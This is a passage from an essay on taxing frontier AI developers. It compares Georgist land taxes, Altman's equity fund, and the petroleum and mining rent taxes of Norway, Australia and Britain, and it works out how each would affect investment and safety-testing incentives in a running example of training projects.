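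Radio spectrum is a better fit for George's tax. Nobody can make more of it, although better equipment can send more data over the same frequencies, and governments already auction it. But frontier models run in data centres connected by cables, so developers need little spectrum, and taxing it would collect little of their profit.

Mineral deposits are fixed, but how many are known depends on exploration. In 1894 Louis Post, a follower of George, advised the state to tax a mine's royalty, which is what the miner pays the landowner for the right to dig. In a text that appears in Wealth and Want's *Prices*, a collection of Georgist writing, he argued that taxing the royalty would not raise the price of the mineral, as a tax on each tonne would. The royalty also gives the tax office a market price for the deposit, unless the miner owns the land.

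Unique datasets vary more in how closely they resemble land. A hospital's 30 years of patient records are similar to land, because the hospital created them to treat patients and a tax on their value to AI developers cannot reduce the supply of existing records. Examples that a company pays experts to write for training models are ordinary capital, because the company will stop commissioning them if a tax takes what they earn. Both kinds of data are hard to value, because owners rarely sell them and the price depends on what data the buyer already has.

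George at first treated both patents and copyrights as fair rewards for labour, but later changed his mind about patents. In *On Patents and Copyrights*, he accepted copyright because it protects only the work that went into a particular book and leaves others free to write a similar one. He rejected patents because they stop people from using what they might have found for themselves. "Discovery can give no right of ownership," he wrote. By that reasoning, a developer owns the particular model it has trained, but has no right to stop others from training similar ones.

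### AI as a tax on human writing

Models learn from the enormous stock of text, pictures and code that people have put online. Vedum (2024), in *Financing change*, asked whether this collective data should count as a jointly owned natural resource, like Norway's oil. Leahey, a tax and technology lawyer, goes further and proposes a severance tax, like the one American states charge on each barrel of oil extracted. The developer would pay for each of its model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training. The money would go into a public investment fund like Alaska's, which paid each resident $1,702 in 2024.

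Leahey suggests starting at millionths or billionths of a penny per parameter and expects tens or hundreds of millions of dollars from each large model, but those rates would raise far less. At a millionth of a penny per parameter, the developer of a trillion-parameter model would owe $10,000. Raising even $10m would take a rate a thousand times higher. Parameter count is also a poor measure of extraction, because a small model can learn from more text than a large one. Developers would respond to a heavy tax by building models with fewer parameters. As with a compute tax, they would owe it even if the model failed.

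A more basic problem with the oil comparison is that a barrel one company pumps is gone, while a web page is still there after a model has learned from it. Past writing is like land in being fixed in supply, but land earns rent because its owner can keep other people off it. Text that every developer can use is like the free field in Doucet's example. It makes all the models better, and competition passes much of the benefit to customers in lower prices. If a developer earns more than its rivals, the difference must come from something the rivals don't have, such as better researchers, more chips or private data.

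Writers may still deserve payment for what developers took from them, but the argument for paying them rests on fairness and copyright, whether or not any developer earns a rent. It also doesn't help determine how much a government could collect before developers stopped investing.

Vedum (2025), in *Tax lessons for governments from Henry George*, concedes that a single land tax would not reach the exceptional profits of multinational companies whose assets can move between countries. He proposes that governments tax those profits through international agreements.

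### Altman's tax on companies and land

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed taxing both land and companies in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. He expected AI to do more of the work that people now do, which would move wealth from labour to the owners of companies and land. Each year, companies above a certain size would give a new American Equity Fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and private landowners would pay it 2.5% of their land's value in cash. The fund would distribute the money and shares to every adult citizen.

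Altman valued American companies at about $50tn and private land at about $30tn, and assumed that both would double in a decade. On those assumptions, 250 million adults would each receive about $13,500 a year. He later became the lead investor in ValueBase, Doucet's land-assessment start-up.

The land half of the plan is a mild version of George's tax. If buyers of land require a 5% return, land prices fall by a third under the formula above, and the fund collects a third of the rent. The company half differs because a company's market value includes everything its investors paid to build. If a company earns only the 10% that its investors require, a yearly tax of 2.5% of its value takes a quarter of that normal return. Suppose the break-even project in the running example pays the tax once, when its success becomes known. It gives up shares worth $1.4bn out of $55bn. Averaged over success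 and failure, investors end up about $0.3bn short of breaking even, so they don't fund it. The good project loses only $0.5bn of its $9bn expected rent.

Altman's low tax rate limits the damage from the tax, but it also gives the public only a small part of any exceptional profit. Taxing companies and land at the same rate ignores the reason economists like to tax land, which is that the tax doesn't reduce the supply of land.

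### The reward for discovery

The economists Zachary Gochenour and Bryan Caplan think George's tax is harmful even for land, because it removes the reward for finding resources and new uses for them (*An entrepreneurial critique of Georgism*, 2013). In a post on his blog Bet On It, *A Search-Theoretic Critique of Georgism*, Caplan gives the example of an oil well that is worth $1m after pumping costs and takes $900,000 of exploration to find. The oil counts as part of the land's unimproved value. With a 99% tax on that value, the owner would still pump oil already found, but nobody would look for more.

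Doucet has two replies. He told Patel that even the most extreme Georgists he knows want to tax only 85% of the rent, which leaves something for the finder. And if discovery needs a reward, the state can pay for it directly, as Norway does when it shares the cost of looking for oil. Caplan's own example shows that one of these replies is better than the other.

| State's share of the well's value | State's share of exploration costs | Finder's profit |
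|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $100,000 |
| 99% | 0 | −$890,000 |
| 85% | 0 | −$750,000 |
| 85% | 85% | $15,000 |

Lowering the rate to 85% hardly helps when exploration costs nearly as much as the oil is worth. Sharing the cost helps more, because the finder pays 15% of the cost and gets 15% of the oil. This cash-flow tax no longer depends on an estimate of what the land was worth before.

The Georgist economist Fred Foldvary replied that the value added by exploration is a capital good, produced by labour and equipment, so George's tax would exempt it. Gochenour quotes this reply in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Progress or Poverty* and answers with the example of a restaurant. An entrepreneur buys an empty lot, guesses correctly that people in the neighbourhood want barbecue sandwiches, and does well for ten years until the building burns down. The empty lot is now worth more than before because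 everyone knows that a restaurant can succeed there. An assessor would call the increase unimproved land value, although the entrepreneur took the risk that revealed it.

This is a fair point, but most of the value of land in a large city can be recognised without a search. Central Manhattan is an obvious place for an office, just as a plot beside a power station with spare capacity is an obvious place for a data centre. Somebody may have spent money to find a less obvious site, but a tax rate below 100% would probably be enough to address this concern for most data-centre land.

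The objection is much stronger when the asset is a model. *Reply to the Caplan and Gochenour critique of Georgism* (Foldvary, 2014) defends George partly by distinguishing discovery from invention. An oil field that nobody finds this year can still be found next year, but a model doesn't exist until someone trains it, so this defence of a land tax doesn't support the same tax on models.

Suppose a state treated each finished model as land and took 85% of what it earned. Investors in even the good project would get back $3bn on average when they need $11bn, so the project would not go ahead. Any heavy tax that only successful projects pay would have the same effect.

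A government might promise to tax only existing models, but investors may not believe it. Gochenour and Caplan argue that investors who have seen one confiscation of land will expect another. They give the extreme example of Uganda, where the dictator Idi Amin expelled about 60,000 people of Indian origin in 1972 and took their property. Few of them or their heirs accepted an offer to return in 1998. A tax that a parliament debates and introduces gradually would cause far less alarm. But developers replace their models so often that investors would soon learn whether the government had kept its promise.

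Model profits resemble land rent in one respect. A developer can charge only for what its model does better than the best free one, just as a landlord can charge only for the advantage over the best free field. Unlike the landlord, the developer loses its advantage if it stops spending. Part of the profit may still be more than the developer needed. If a rival would have produced much the same model six months later, the winner's work gives society the model only six months sooner, but the winner may earn a large profit for years. This is a reason to look for a tax on model profits that leaves developers enough to continue, but George's tax provides no way to work out how much that is.

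### A site tax and the developer's safety budget

A tax on a data-centre site doesn't depend on the developer's profits, or on whether the chips inside run safety tests or train a more powerful model. If landowners bear the tax, n and f are both zero in the multiplier (1 − f)/(1 − n), so the multiplier is 1 and testing that returned $1.50 per dollar before the tax still returns $1.50.

The tax would raise little, however. Land, buildings and grid connections make up about a fifth of the cost of a data centre. Suppose the same share applies to the $6bn that the developer in the running example spends on compute, and that a quarter of that share pays for location. The land rent is then $300m, and an 85% tax on it raises $255m. The state collects this on both the good project and the break-even project without stopping either. Spending it on safety research would add about a quarter to the developer's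 own $1bn safety budget. But the tax falls entirely on landowners and leaves the $9bn of rent in the good project untaxed.

If landowners somehow passed on the whole tax, compute would cost about 4% more and the break-even project would no longer be worth funding. The Danish price results make this hard to rule out completely. George also expected his tax to force the owners of idle land to build on it or sell it, which might make sites cheaper and speed up construction. Nielsson and colleagues found no sign of this on empty Danish plots, so a site tax would probably do little to speed up data centre construction.

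Because the tax leaves model profits alone, the developer has as much to lose from an accident as before, and as much to gain from beating its rivals. Altman's yearly tax on company value would reduce both. If a company expects steady profits indefinitely and its investors require a 10% annual return, a 2.5% tax lowers the value of those profits by a fifth, while the state pays none of the cost of protecting them. The multiplier is therefore 0.8, and the testing returns $1.20 per dollar instead of $1.50.

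## Norway's petroleum tax

Norway takes 78% of the profit from its offshore oil and gas. Companies still invest heavily there because the state bears most of their costs as well as taking most of their income. The Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *Revised national budget 2026* (2026) forecasts investment of about NOK 283bn this year, or roughly $31bn. In 2012 the International Monetary Fund thought Norway had perhaps come closer than any other country to a pure tax on rent. The Oslo economist Lund (2014) quotes that judgement in *State participation and taxation in Norwegian petroleum* and broadly agrees, but warns other countries against copying the system unconditionally.

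### How the tax bill is calculated

Oil companies pay two taxes on the same profit, the ordinary company tax of 22% and a special tax of 71.8%. They deduct the company tax before they calculate the special tax, so the combined rate is 78%. On an extra 100 kroner of profit, a company pays 22 kroner in company tax and then 71.8% of the remaining 78 kroner, which is 56 kroner.

*The petroleum tax system*, on the official website norskpetroleum.no, sets out the steps. Suppose a company with no debt sells oil for NOK 1,000m, spends NOK 200m on running its fields and invests NOK 300m in a new platform.

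| NOK m | Company tax | Special tax |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Running costs | −200 | −200 |
| Investment | −50 | −300 |
| Company tax | | −165 |
| Taxable profit | 750 | 335 |
| Tax rate | 22% | 71.8% |
| Tax | 165 | 241 |

The company can deduct the whole investment at once under the special tax, but only over six years under the company tax. It therefore pays NOK 406m this year, or 81% of the NOK 500m it has left after its spending. The remaining deductions will save it about NOK 16m, bringing the total down to NOK 390m, or 78%. Companies can deduct interest under the company tax but not under the special tax.

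Oil companies often sell their oil to affiliates, and at these tax rates they would gain a lot by underpricing it. A Petroleum Price Council therefore collects information from the companies and sets official reference prices, called norm prices, which the companies must use to calculate their taxable income from oil. For gas, the tax office accepts the actual sale price.

A company can deduct a loss on one field from its profits on another. If it makes a loss overall, the state pays it 71.8% of that loss in the following year's tax settlement. The company also gets a deduction worth a further 6.2% of the loss. According to EY (2021), this deduction earns no interest and the company can use it only once it has taxable income, so a new company whose only well is dry will never use it.

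### What the state collects

The ministry estimates that the state will receive NOK 686bn from petroleum in 2026, after its own costs, up from about NOK 664bn in 2025. Offshore Energy's *Norwegian oil & gas cash flow surpasses $74 billion* gives the dollar value. NVIDIA's operating income in its latest quarter alone was slightly higher than that amount.

Taxes account for about NOK 386bn of the total. Most of the rest comes from the state's direct stakes in oil and gas fields and from dividends on its 67% holding in the oil company Equinor. The Norwegian Tax Administration's *Instalment Tax 2026* gives a higher tax figure of NOK 417bn because it counts all the tax on 2026 profits, including the five of the ten instalments that companies pay in the first half of 2027.

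The money goes into a national investment fund, usually called the oil fund. It held NOK 22,014bn on 30 September 2026 (NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal*, 2026), or about $2.3tn (Jornal Económico's *Noruega*, 2026). Its value had fallen by NOK 670bn in three months, nearly as much as the state expects from petroleum all year. The government plans to spend NOK 608.4bn of oil money in 2027, or 2.7% of the fund (tu.no's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år*, 2026).

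The fund's size is a poor measure of how well the tax captures rent, because the fund also includes income from the state's own stakes and returns on money that Norway invested years ago, mostly in shares.

### From royalties to cash flow

Norway's early rules were far from neutral. In 1965 oil companies owed a company tax of 41.8% and a 10% royalty, charged on the value of the oil regardless of what it cost to produce. A barrel that costs $56 to produce and sells for $60 is worth pumping, but a 10% royalty turns the $4 profit into a $2 loss. In 1972 Norway replaced the flat royalty on oil with a sliding scale of 8% to 16%.

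Parliament added a special tax of 25% in 1975, which brought the combined rate on profits to 75.8%. It raised the combined rate to 85.8% in 1980, after oil prices rose, and cut it to 80.8% in 1986, after they fell. A company could therefore deduct its investment at one rate and pay tax on the resulting income at another.

The state's ownership also gave it a large part of the successes and little of the cost of the failures. The state founded Statoil, now Equinor, in 1972 and gave the company a share in many licences. The other companies paid Statoil's part of the exploration costs, and in some licences Statoil's share grew as the field produced more.

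The reforms began in 1986, when Norway started to phase out the royalty. In 1992 it lowered the company tax to 28% and raised the special tax to 50%, and the combined rate has been 78% since. It also ended Statoil's exemption from exploration costs and, in new licences, the increases in its share of large fields.

Newcomers were still at a disadvantage because an established producer that drilled a dry well could deduct the cost at once from its income elsewhere, while a company with no income had to wait. Parliament chose to help the newcomers rather than ban deductions across fields, which would have treated companies equally by making them all wait. From 2002 newcomers could carry losses forward with interest, and from 2005 the state paid them the tax value of their exploration losses in cash. It did the same for any losses left over when a company shut down. Lund, who had calculated the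 harm from unequal treatment of losses in 1992, would like to think that this work helped inspire the refunds.

In 2020, during the pandemic, Parliament made the tax more generous than a neutral one. For every 100 kroner a company invested, it could immediately deduct 124 kroner from the special tax base. At the special tax rate of 56%, this saved 69 kroner, and ordinary company tax deductions saved another 22 kroner over six years. At a 10% discount rate, the state therefore covered about 87% of the cost but took only 78% of the income. Suppose a platform cost NOK 100m and would bring in income with a present value of NOK 80m. The company would pay about NOK 13m after tax and keep NOK 17.6m, gaining about NOK 4.6m from a project that lost NOK 20m before tax.

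The offer covered all investment in 2020 and 2021, and later investment in projects whose plans companies submitted before 2023. Parliament reduced the extra 24% in steps to 12.4%. Companies hurried to qualify, and in *Oil and Gas in Norway* the law firm BAHR attributes the large number of development plans to these terms. Some of the present investment is therefore a response to a subsidy, and the ministry expects investment to fall as the big projects finish. In November companies cut their investment plans for 2026 and raised those for 2027, according to Offshore Engineer's *Norway's Oil and Gas Spending Outlook Shifts Toward 2027* (2026).

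Norway's special petroleum tax became a cash-flow tax in 2022. Because it now refunds its share of every loss, the government abolished the separate refund for exploration. The old refund covered 78% of exploration costs, and the new one covers 71.8%. The Norwegian Government acknowledged in its *Proposed amendment to the petroleum taxation system* that some exploration companies might temporarily have less cash.

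### Interest instead of refunds

In 1975, Ross Garnaut and Anthony Clunies Ross proposed a different way of dealing with losses. Under their resource rent tax, a company pays nothing until it has recovered its spending plus interest at the rate of return its investors require. The state then takes a share of what the company earns beyond that. A company that loses money carries the loss forward, with interest, and deducts it from later income.

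For a project that is certain to cover its costs, this works as well as a refund. If a company spends $10bn and is sure to receive $11bn a year later, it deducts $11bn, owes no tax and keeps its full 10% return. But the original proposal gives nothing to a company that shuts down with unused deductions, which happens four times in five in the running example.

Under a 78% tax with no refund, if the break-even project succeeds, the developer deducts its $10bn from receipts of $55bn, pays $35.1bn in tax and keeps $19.9bn. With a one-in-five chance of success, it keeps $3.98bn on average, which is worth $3.6bn today. Investors who put in $10bn therefore face an expected loss of $6.4bn.

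| Value to investors today, $bn | Break-even project | Good project |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0 | 8.2 |
| 78% tax, loss deductible only if the project succeeds | −6.4 | −4.6 |
| The same, with 10% interest on the loss | −6.2 | −4.4 |
| Norway's present rules, for a new company | −1.2 | 0.6 |
| 78% tax, state pays its share of spending at once | 0 | 1.8 |

Ten per cent interest barely helps, because the developer has only a one-in-five chance of using the deduction. To leave both projects in the same position as an immediate refund would, the interest rate would have to be 450%, so that the $10bn grew into a deduction of $55bn. But a project with an even chance of success would need only 120%, and a tax office can't know each project's odds. Lund concludes that no tax on a risky activity can be neutral unless it treats gains and losses alike.

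Paying interest on deferred deductions can work if the state guarantees that the company will eventually get the money. The deduction is then as safe as a government bond, so investors who dislike risk will accept a correspondingly low rate. The higher rate that Garnaut and Clunies Ross suggested would overpay them.

The fourth row applies Norway's present rules to a developer with no other income, assuming the state pays no interest while the developer waits for the refund. The break-even project loses $1.2bn. A little over half of this comes from waiting a year for the 71.8% refund, and the rest from the 6.2% that the developer will probably never use. Norway doesn't intend the ordinary company tax to be neutral, since companies in other industries pay it too. A company that could deduct the $10bn at once from other income taxed at 78% would still break even.

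A developer could borrow against its refund to cover the wait. When the government proposed the 2022 rules, it agreed to let companies pledge the refund to a lender. But the law firm BAHR, in *Norwegian Government proposes to change the current petroleum tax system*, expected this to be of limited use because the bank would share liability if the tax office later changed its assessment of the loss.

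### The state as part-owner

Before the tax applies, the state often takes a direct share of a field. It sets the share when it awards the licence, then pays that fraction of the costs and receives the same fraction of the income (norskpetroleum.no, *The government's revenues*). The state-owned company Petoro manages these stakes, which amount to about 30% of Norway's oil and gas reserves (Petoro). They brought in NOK 243bn in 2025, and a valuation in August 2026 put them at NOK 1.41tn, or $150bn (Offshore Engineer, *Norwegian Oil Licenses Value at $150b*).

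The state's ownership share of a field ranges from zero to 58%. At 58%, the private partners own 42% and pay 78% tax on their profit, so the state receives 58% + 0.78 × 42%, or about 91%, of the field's profit and bears about 91% of its costs. Because the ownership share is fixed beforehand and applies to costs as well as income, it is as neutral as a cash-flow tax.

This lets Norway take more from promising fields without passing a law for each one. The state can judge a field's prospects from its geology and what companies have found nearby. It would have more trouble judging the prospects of a training run, because the developer knows much more than any ministry about what the model is likely to do.

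Norway has a further reason to keep the tax as well as its ownership stakes. The United States recognises both Norwegian taxes as taxes, so American oil companies don't pay again at home on the same income. If Norway relied on ownership alone, the companies would also owe the American tax, which would probably distort their decisions.

### Did refunds bring in new companies?

The number of oil companies in Norway rose from 30 in 2000–2002 to more than 50 in 2007–2011, and spending on exploration and other investment also grew. Lund takes this as support for the reforms and notes that the rise began in 2003, when the oil price was still low.

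The timing fits the 2002 rules on carrying losses forward better than the 2005 refund, which came after the rise had begun. The oil price then climbed steeply, which would have attracted companies under almost any tax. Without comparing Norway to a similar country that kept its old rules, nobody can tell how many of the new companies came because of the refunds. Still, given these figures, it is hard to argue that a 78% tax must put off investors.

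### What carries over to AI

An oil field can't leave Norway, so if one company finds the terms unattractive, the state can offer the licence to another, and the oil will still be there in ten years. An AI developer, however, can train its next model in another country, and few companies could take its place.

Even a neutral tax can give a company a reason to move. Under Norway's 78% rate with full refunds, the good project is still worth doing and leaves investors an average of $1.98bn of rent. In a country with a 21% cash-flow tax, it would leave them $7.11bn. A developer with only one team able to train the model would choose the second country unless moving cost it more than about $5bn.

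Refunds make the problem worse. A state could pay $7.8bn towards a training run and then see the developer transfer the finished model, which is only a set of files, to a foreign subsidiary before it earned anything. The state could treat the transfer as a sale and tax the model's value, but it would have to estimate that value because a frontier model's parameters have no market price. Developers' public token prices would help to check ordinary sales, but they don't show what one subsidiary should pay another for the model itself.

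A government would also have to be willing to risk large losses. If five developers each started a $10bn project, the treasury would contribute $39bn. Even if each project's 80% chance of failure were independent of the others, all five would fail about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and the treasury would get nothing back. The risk is probably higher than that, because a fall in demand for AI would hurt all five.

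Norway can afford such payments more easily. At the end of 2024 the state had direct stakes in 44 producing fields, and the income from them helps to pay for the dry wells. When exploration began, Norway had no such income, and it chose rules that left most of the risk with the companies. Its output per head was 94% of the average for rich countries in 1970, compared with 179% in 2012. Lund thinks a lopsided tax may be unavoidable for a poorer country at the outset.

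Lund also suggests gentler ways to begin, such as issuing licences slowly, so that the state never has to fund too many uncertain projects at once and can learn from the early ones. For AI, this would mean limiting the number of large training runs, which some people already want for safety reasons. But the state would need the power to license training runs. Norway has that power over oil because it owns the resource.

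Another option is to start with a low neutral rate and raise it as the prospects become clearer, but raising the rate reduces the after-tax return on earlier safety spending. If a developer deducts its testing at 20% and later pays 78% on the profit that the testing protects, the multiplier (1 − f)/(1 − n) from the earlier calculation is 0.22/0.80, or 0.275. Testing that returned $1.50 per dollar before tax then returns $0.41. For the similar problem in oil, Lund proposes keeping the tax rate steady and taking larger ownership shares in new licences only, so that each project would keep the same terms from start to finish.

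### Spending at 22 cents on the dollar

With full refunds, a dollar of spending costs a Norwegian oil company 22 cents after tax, so the company has an incentive to spend more than a project needs whenever some of the benefit is untaxed.

Lund points out that an international company has an incentive to test new technology and train its staff in whichever country bears most of the cost. An AI developer would have the same incentive. Suppose a $100m experiment produces nothing of value at home but earns $40m for a foreign subsidiary that pays no tax. The developer pays $22m after tax and so makes a net gain of $18m, even though the experiment cost $60m more than it earned.

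Companies can also shift costs on paper. Suppose a developer rents chips from a cloud company in the same group, and the cloud company pays tax at only 21%. Inflating the bill by $1bn cuts the developer's tax by $780m and raises the cloud company's by $210m, so the group gains $570m without doing any extra training. Tax officials could at least compare the bill with what outside customers pay for similar chips, which is easier than pricing a model.

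Norway relies partly on the companies to watch each other. It awards almost every licence to a group of companies, usually one the authorities put together. One company, the operator, runs the field, and the others pay their share of the bills and have a say in important decisions. The partners have reason to object if the operator charges the group for an experiment that helps only itself, but less reason if they can all learn from it. Lund counts the resulting spread of technology as a benefit to the country.

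This safeguard is plausible, but Lund argues for it without measuring how much waste it prevents. The partners' incentive to prevent waste is also weak. If a partner owns 30% of a field and the operator wastes NOK 100m, the partner loses NOK 30m before tax but only NOK 6.6m after tax. Petoro has more reason to complain, because its losses fall entirely on the state, but voting rules stop it from forming a majority alone.

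The same arrangement would be awkward for AI. Rival developers that shared a training run could check each other's costs and might notice unsafe shortcuts, but they would also learn each other's methods, which would spread powerful capabilities to more companies. Norway's method of awarding licences may be more useful. Officials judge applicants on technical competence and financial strength, and have used new awards to reward or punish past performance. A government that licensed training runs could similarly give weight to a developer's safety record.

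### Safety and dismantling costs

Oil companies deduct the cost of removing old platforms like other expenses. If removal costs NOK 1bn, a company with enough other income bears NOK 220m. A company with no income left gets the 71.8% refund and bears NOK 282m. Until the 2022 reform, it could also claim the rest of the tax relief when it shut down, as the law firm Arntzen de Besche explains in *Proposed amendments to the petroleum tax regime*.

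AI has costs of this kind too. A developer may have to keep the files of a dangerous model secure long after it has stopped selling access to it, or repair damage from an accident that has ended its sales. A refund makes it more likely that the company can pay for this work. It doesn't give the company a reason to do the work, because removing a platform or guarding an unused model brings in no money and the company still pays 22% of the cost. The law has to require the work, and the refund only makes it less expensive to comply.

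Under Norway's present rules, a new developer would recover 71.8% of its spending on pre-release safety testing a year later, and a further 6.2% only if the model succeeded. Together these have a present value of about 66% of the spending. The profit that the testing protects would be taxed at the full 78%, so the multiplier is about 0.65, and testing that returned $1.50 per dollar before tax would return $0.98. Allowing for the half of each year's tax that profitable companies pay the following year would raise this to slightly above a dollar, but testing that was clearly worthwhile would still become marginal.

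A short delay is so costly because the tax rate is high. If the tax were 20% and the whole refund came a year late, the same testing would still return $1.47. A government that wants to tax AI at a rate close to Norway's therefore has to pay refunds promptly and in full, or it will discourage safety work at companies with no other income.

It is hard to tell whether making safety spending cheaper for oil companies has prevented accidents offshore. In March 1980 the Alexander L. Kielland, a floating platform that housed oil workers, capsized in Norwegian waters, killing 123 people. The combined tax rate was already above 75%, so profitable oil companies bore less than a quarter of the cost of any safety measure they paid for. The disaster shows that a large deduction doesn't guarantee safety, but one accident is little evidence of the deduction's overall effect. The tax rate is the same across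 all Norwegian fields, so researchers can't compare heavily taxed fields with lightly taxed ones. They could compare fields with large and small state shares, but the state tends to take larger shares in more promising fields, which may differ in other ways that affect safety.

A high tax also gives the government a stake in the industry's profits. Petroleum taxes made up 32% of Norway's tax revenue in 2022, a year of high prices, according to the Norwegian Government's *Overview of the tax system*. If a treasury took 78% of AI profits, a safety pause that reduced a developer's pre-tax profit by $10bn would cost the treasury $7.8bn. An accident that shut the industry down would also cost the treasury 78% of the lost profits, but it might never happen, whereas a pause would reduce revenue in this year's budget.

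## Australia's mining tax and Britain's energy levy

Norway has taxed oil profits at the same combined rate since 1992. Australia dropped one tax on mining rents before it took effect and repealed its replacement after just over two years. Britain has changed its tax rate on North Sea profits seven times since 2011.

### Australia's plan of 2010

In May 2010 Kevin Rudd's Labor government announced a Resource Super Profits Tax, to start in July 2012. Miners would pay 40% of their profits after deducting costs and an allowance for capital, and the federal government would reimburse the royalties they paid to the states (Parliamentary Budget Office, 2023). Like Norway's early royalty on oil, the state royalties could make a marginal project unprofitable, so replacing them with a rent tax should make more mines worth opening. Modelling in the Australian Government's *2010‑11 Budget* (2010) predicted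 that the reform would eventually raise the resource sector's output by 5.5% and its employment by 7%.

Mining companies would write off their investments gradually and carry losses forward with interest. If a project closed with unused losses, the state would pay the company 40% of them. The interest makes up for the delay in the state's contribution, which is why *Resource Super Profits Tax*, a briefing by the law firm JWS, calls this kind of tax equivalent to a cash-flow tax.

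The interest rate was to be the yield on long-term government bonds, a choice that Mondaq's *Resource super profits tax and the federal budget* calls "highly controversial". A rate that low is enough only if companies are sure of getting the refund. Miners had reason to doubt they would, because the Greens supported the tax but opposed paying miners for their losses, and the party was expected, based on polls, to hold the balance of power in the Senate.

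### The deal with the big miners

The mining industry ran a national advertising campaign against the tax. The tax would also apply to existing mines, so their owners stood to lose money regardless of its effect on new investment. In June 2010 Labor replaced Rudd with his deputy, Julia Gillard, who reached a deal with BHP Billiton, Rio Tinto and Xstrata on 2 July. Smaller miners were not part of the talks. The deal cleared the way for an early election, according to Reuters (2010).

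The new Minerals Resource Rent Tax covered only iron ore and coal. Its headline rate was 30%, but an allowance for the miners' own expertise reduced the effective rate to 22.5%, according to a summary from the Parliament of Australia. Miners with resource profits below A$50m a year owed nothing. The tax raised the interest on losses to the bond rate plus seven percentage points but dropped the refund for failed projects.

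Applying both taxes to the running example shows how much that refund was worth. The calculation assumes that the bond rate is 5%, there are no other taxes, and each project ends after a year.

| Value to investors today, $bn | Break-even project | Good project |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0 | 8.2 |
| 40% tax, 5% interest, refund on failure | −0.2 | 4.7 |
| 22.5% tax, 12% interest, no refund | −1.8 | 4.5 |

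Investors in both projects do worse under the lower-rate tax because they have a four-in-five chance of never using their deduction. A large miner with many profitable mines is less affected, since it can deduct one mine's loss from another's profit. The companies that negotiated the deal were miners of this kind, so they needed the refund least.

### Why the mining tax raised so little

In July 2010 the government expected the new tax to raise A$10.5bn in its first two years. It raised A$340m, about 3% of the forecast, according to the Australian Treasury's *Repeal of the Minerals Resource Rent Tax* (2014). Fewer than 20 companies paid anything, while more than 125 others filled in the forms but owed nothing. That document came from the government repealing the tax, and its headline comparison is with A$12bn, the forecast for Rudd's abandoned version.

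The forecast was questionable from the start. A committee of the Parliament of Australia asked why a tax with a lower rate, larger allowances and fewer minerals would raise only A$1.5bn less over two years than the original. The second forecast most likely assumed higher mining profits.

Much of the shortfall came from the treatment of existing mines. Owners could deduct a mine's market value on 1 May 2010, including the mining rights, over up to 25 years. That value already included the profits buyers expected, so the deduction sheltered much of the known rent. Miners could also credit their state royalties against the tax.

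Suppose a mine was worth A$10bn in May 2010. It has A$500m of yearly costs and pays a 7.5% royalty.

| A$m a year | High price | Price 20% lower | Price 40% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 2,000 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Profit before royalties | 1,500 | 1,100 | 700 |
| Tax at 22.5%, after deducting A$400m for the mine's value | 248 | 158 | 68 |
| Royalty credit | 150 | 120 | 90 |
| Mining tax due | 98 | 38 | 0 |

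A 20% fall in the price cuts the tax by about 60%, and a 40% fall eliminates it, although the mine still earns A$700m. When prices were lower than the Treasury had assumed, this tax therefore lost far more revenue than a simple tax would have.

But low prices can't fully explain why the miners owed so little. In the second half of 2013, ore sold for more than US$130 a tonne and the profits of Australia's three big iron ore miners rose 81% to A$16.1bn, yet only BHP owed any of the tax, according to *Australia’s mining tax expected revenue continues to disappoint*. The deductions, which the government had granted to end a political fight, kept the miners' tax bills low.

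The tax also ended for political reasons. The conservative parties had promised to repeal it, and after winning power in 2013 they could point out that Labor had tied A$17bn of spending over four years to revenue that never came. In the June quarter of 2014 the tax raised A$600,000, against a forecast of A$150m (Australian Treasury's *Mining Tax Failure* (2014)). The government got the repeal through the Senate that September in a deal with the party of Clive Palmer, a mining magnate. By then the tax was forecast in the latest budget to raise only A$300m in total, so repealing it cost almost nothing.

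### Britain's levy since 2022

Britain normally taxes North Sea oil and gas profits at 40%, made up of a 30% corporation tax and a 10% supplementary charge. In May 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had sharply raised energy prices, Boris Johnson's government added a temporary Energy Profits Levy of 25%.

To protect investment, the levy included an extra deduction, so a company that invested £100 could deduct £180 from the profits subject to the levy. Together with relief under the permanent taxes, this reduced its tax by £91.25, according to *Increase and extension of Energy Profits Levy*, a note by the law firm CMS. Of that, £65 came from deducting the investment at the full 65% rate, £20 from the extra deduction and £6.25 from an older allowance. The figures in the last row of the table are calculated the same way.

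| From | Levy | Total tax rate | Planned end | Relief per £100 of ordinary investment | Relief per £100 spent on cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 25% | 65% | December 2025 | £91.25 | £91.25 |
| January 2023 | 35% | 75% | March 2028 | £91.40 | £109.25 |
| November 2024 | 38% | 78% | March 2030 | £84.25 | £109.33 |

The Conservatives also announced an extension of the levy to March 2029, but it does not appear to have become law before they lost the 2024 election (Full Fact's *The Conservatives*, 2026). Labour then extended the levy to 2030 and abolished the extra deduction for ordinary investment, which the Treasury had called "unjustifiably generous" (Pinsent Masons' *UK oil and gas profits tax rate increased*).

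The levy will end early if average oil and gas prices both stay below set thresholds for six months. In March 2026 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's fiscal watchdog, expected this to happen in September 2027. Energy prices then jumped, and the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, moved the expected date to September 2029. The OBR now expects the levy to raise £9bn over five years, up from £2.5bn.

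A permanent Oil and Gas Revenue Levy will follow, taking 35% of revenue above a threshold price. For 2026–27 the threshold is $90 a barrel for oil and 90p a therm for gas, according to AGCC's *Government publishes full details of post EPL North Sea tax regime*. A company that sells a barrel for $100 will owe $3.50, whatever the barrel cost to produce. Revenue above a threshold is a crude measure of rent, but investors will know the rule before they spend. A levy like this would not transfer easily to AI, because the price of a token can fall sharply while the companies selling tokens grow richer.

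### The same 78% as in Norway

Britain and Norway now have the same headline rate, but Britain pays no refund like Norway's. A new company in Britain must wait to use its losses against future profits, which may never come. In the running example, this raises the investors' loss on the break-even project from $1.2bn to $6.4bn. The UK government's *Government revenues from oil and gas production September 2025* (2025) explains that companies also cannot deduct the cost of dismantling old platforms, or losses from before the levy began, from the profits it taxes.

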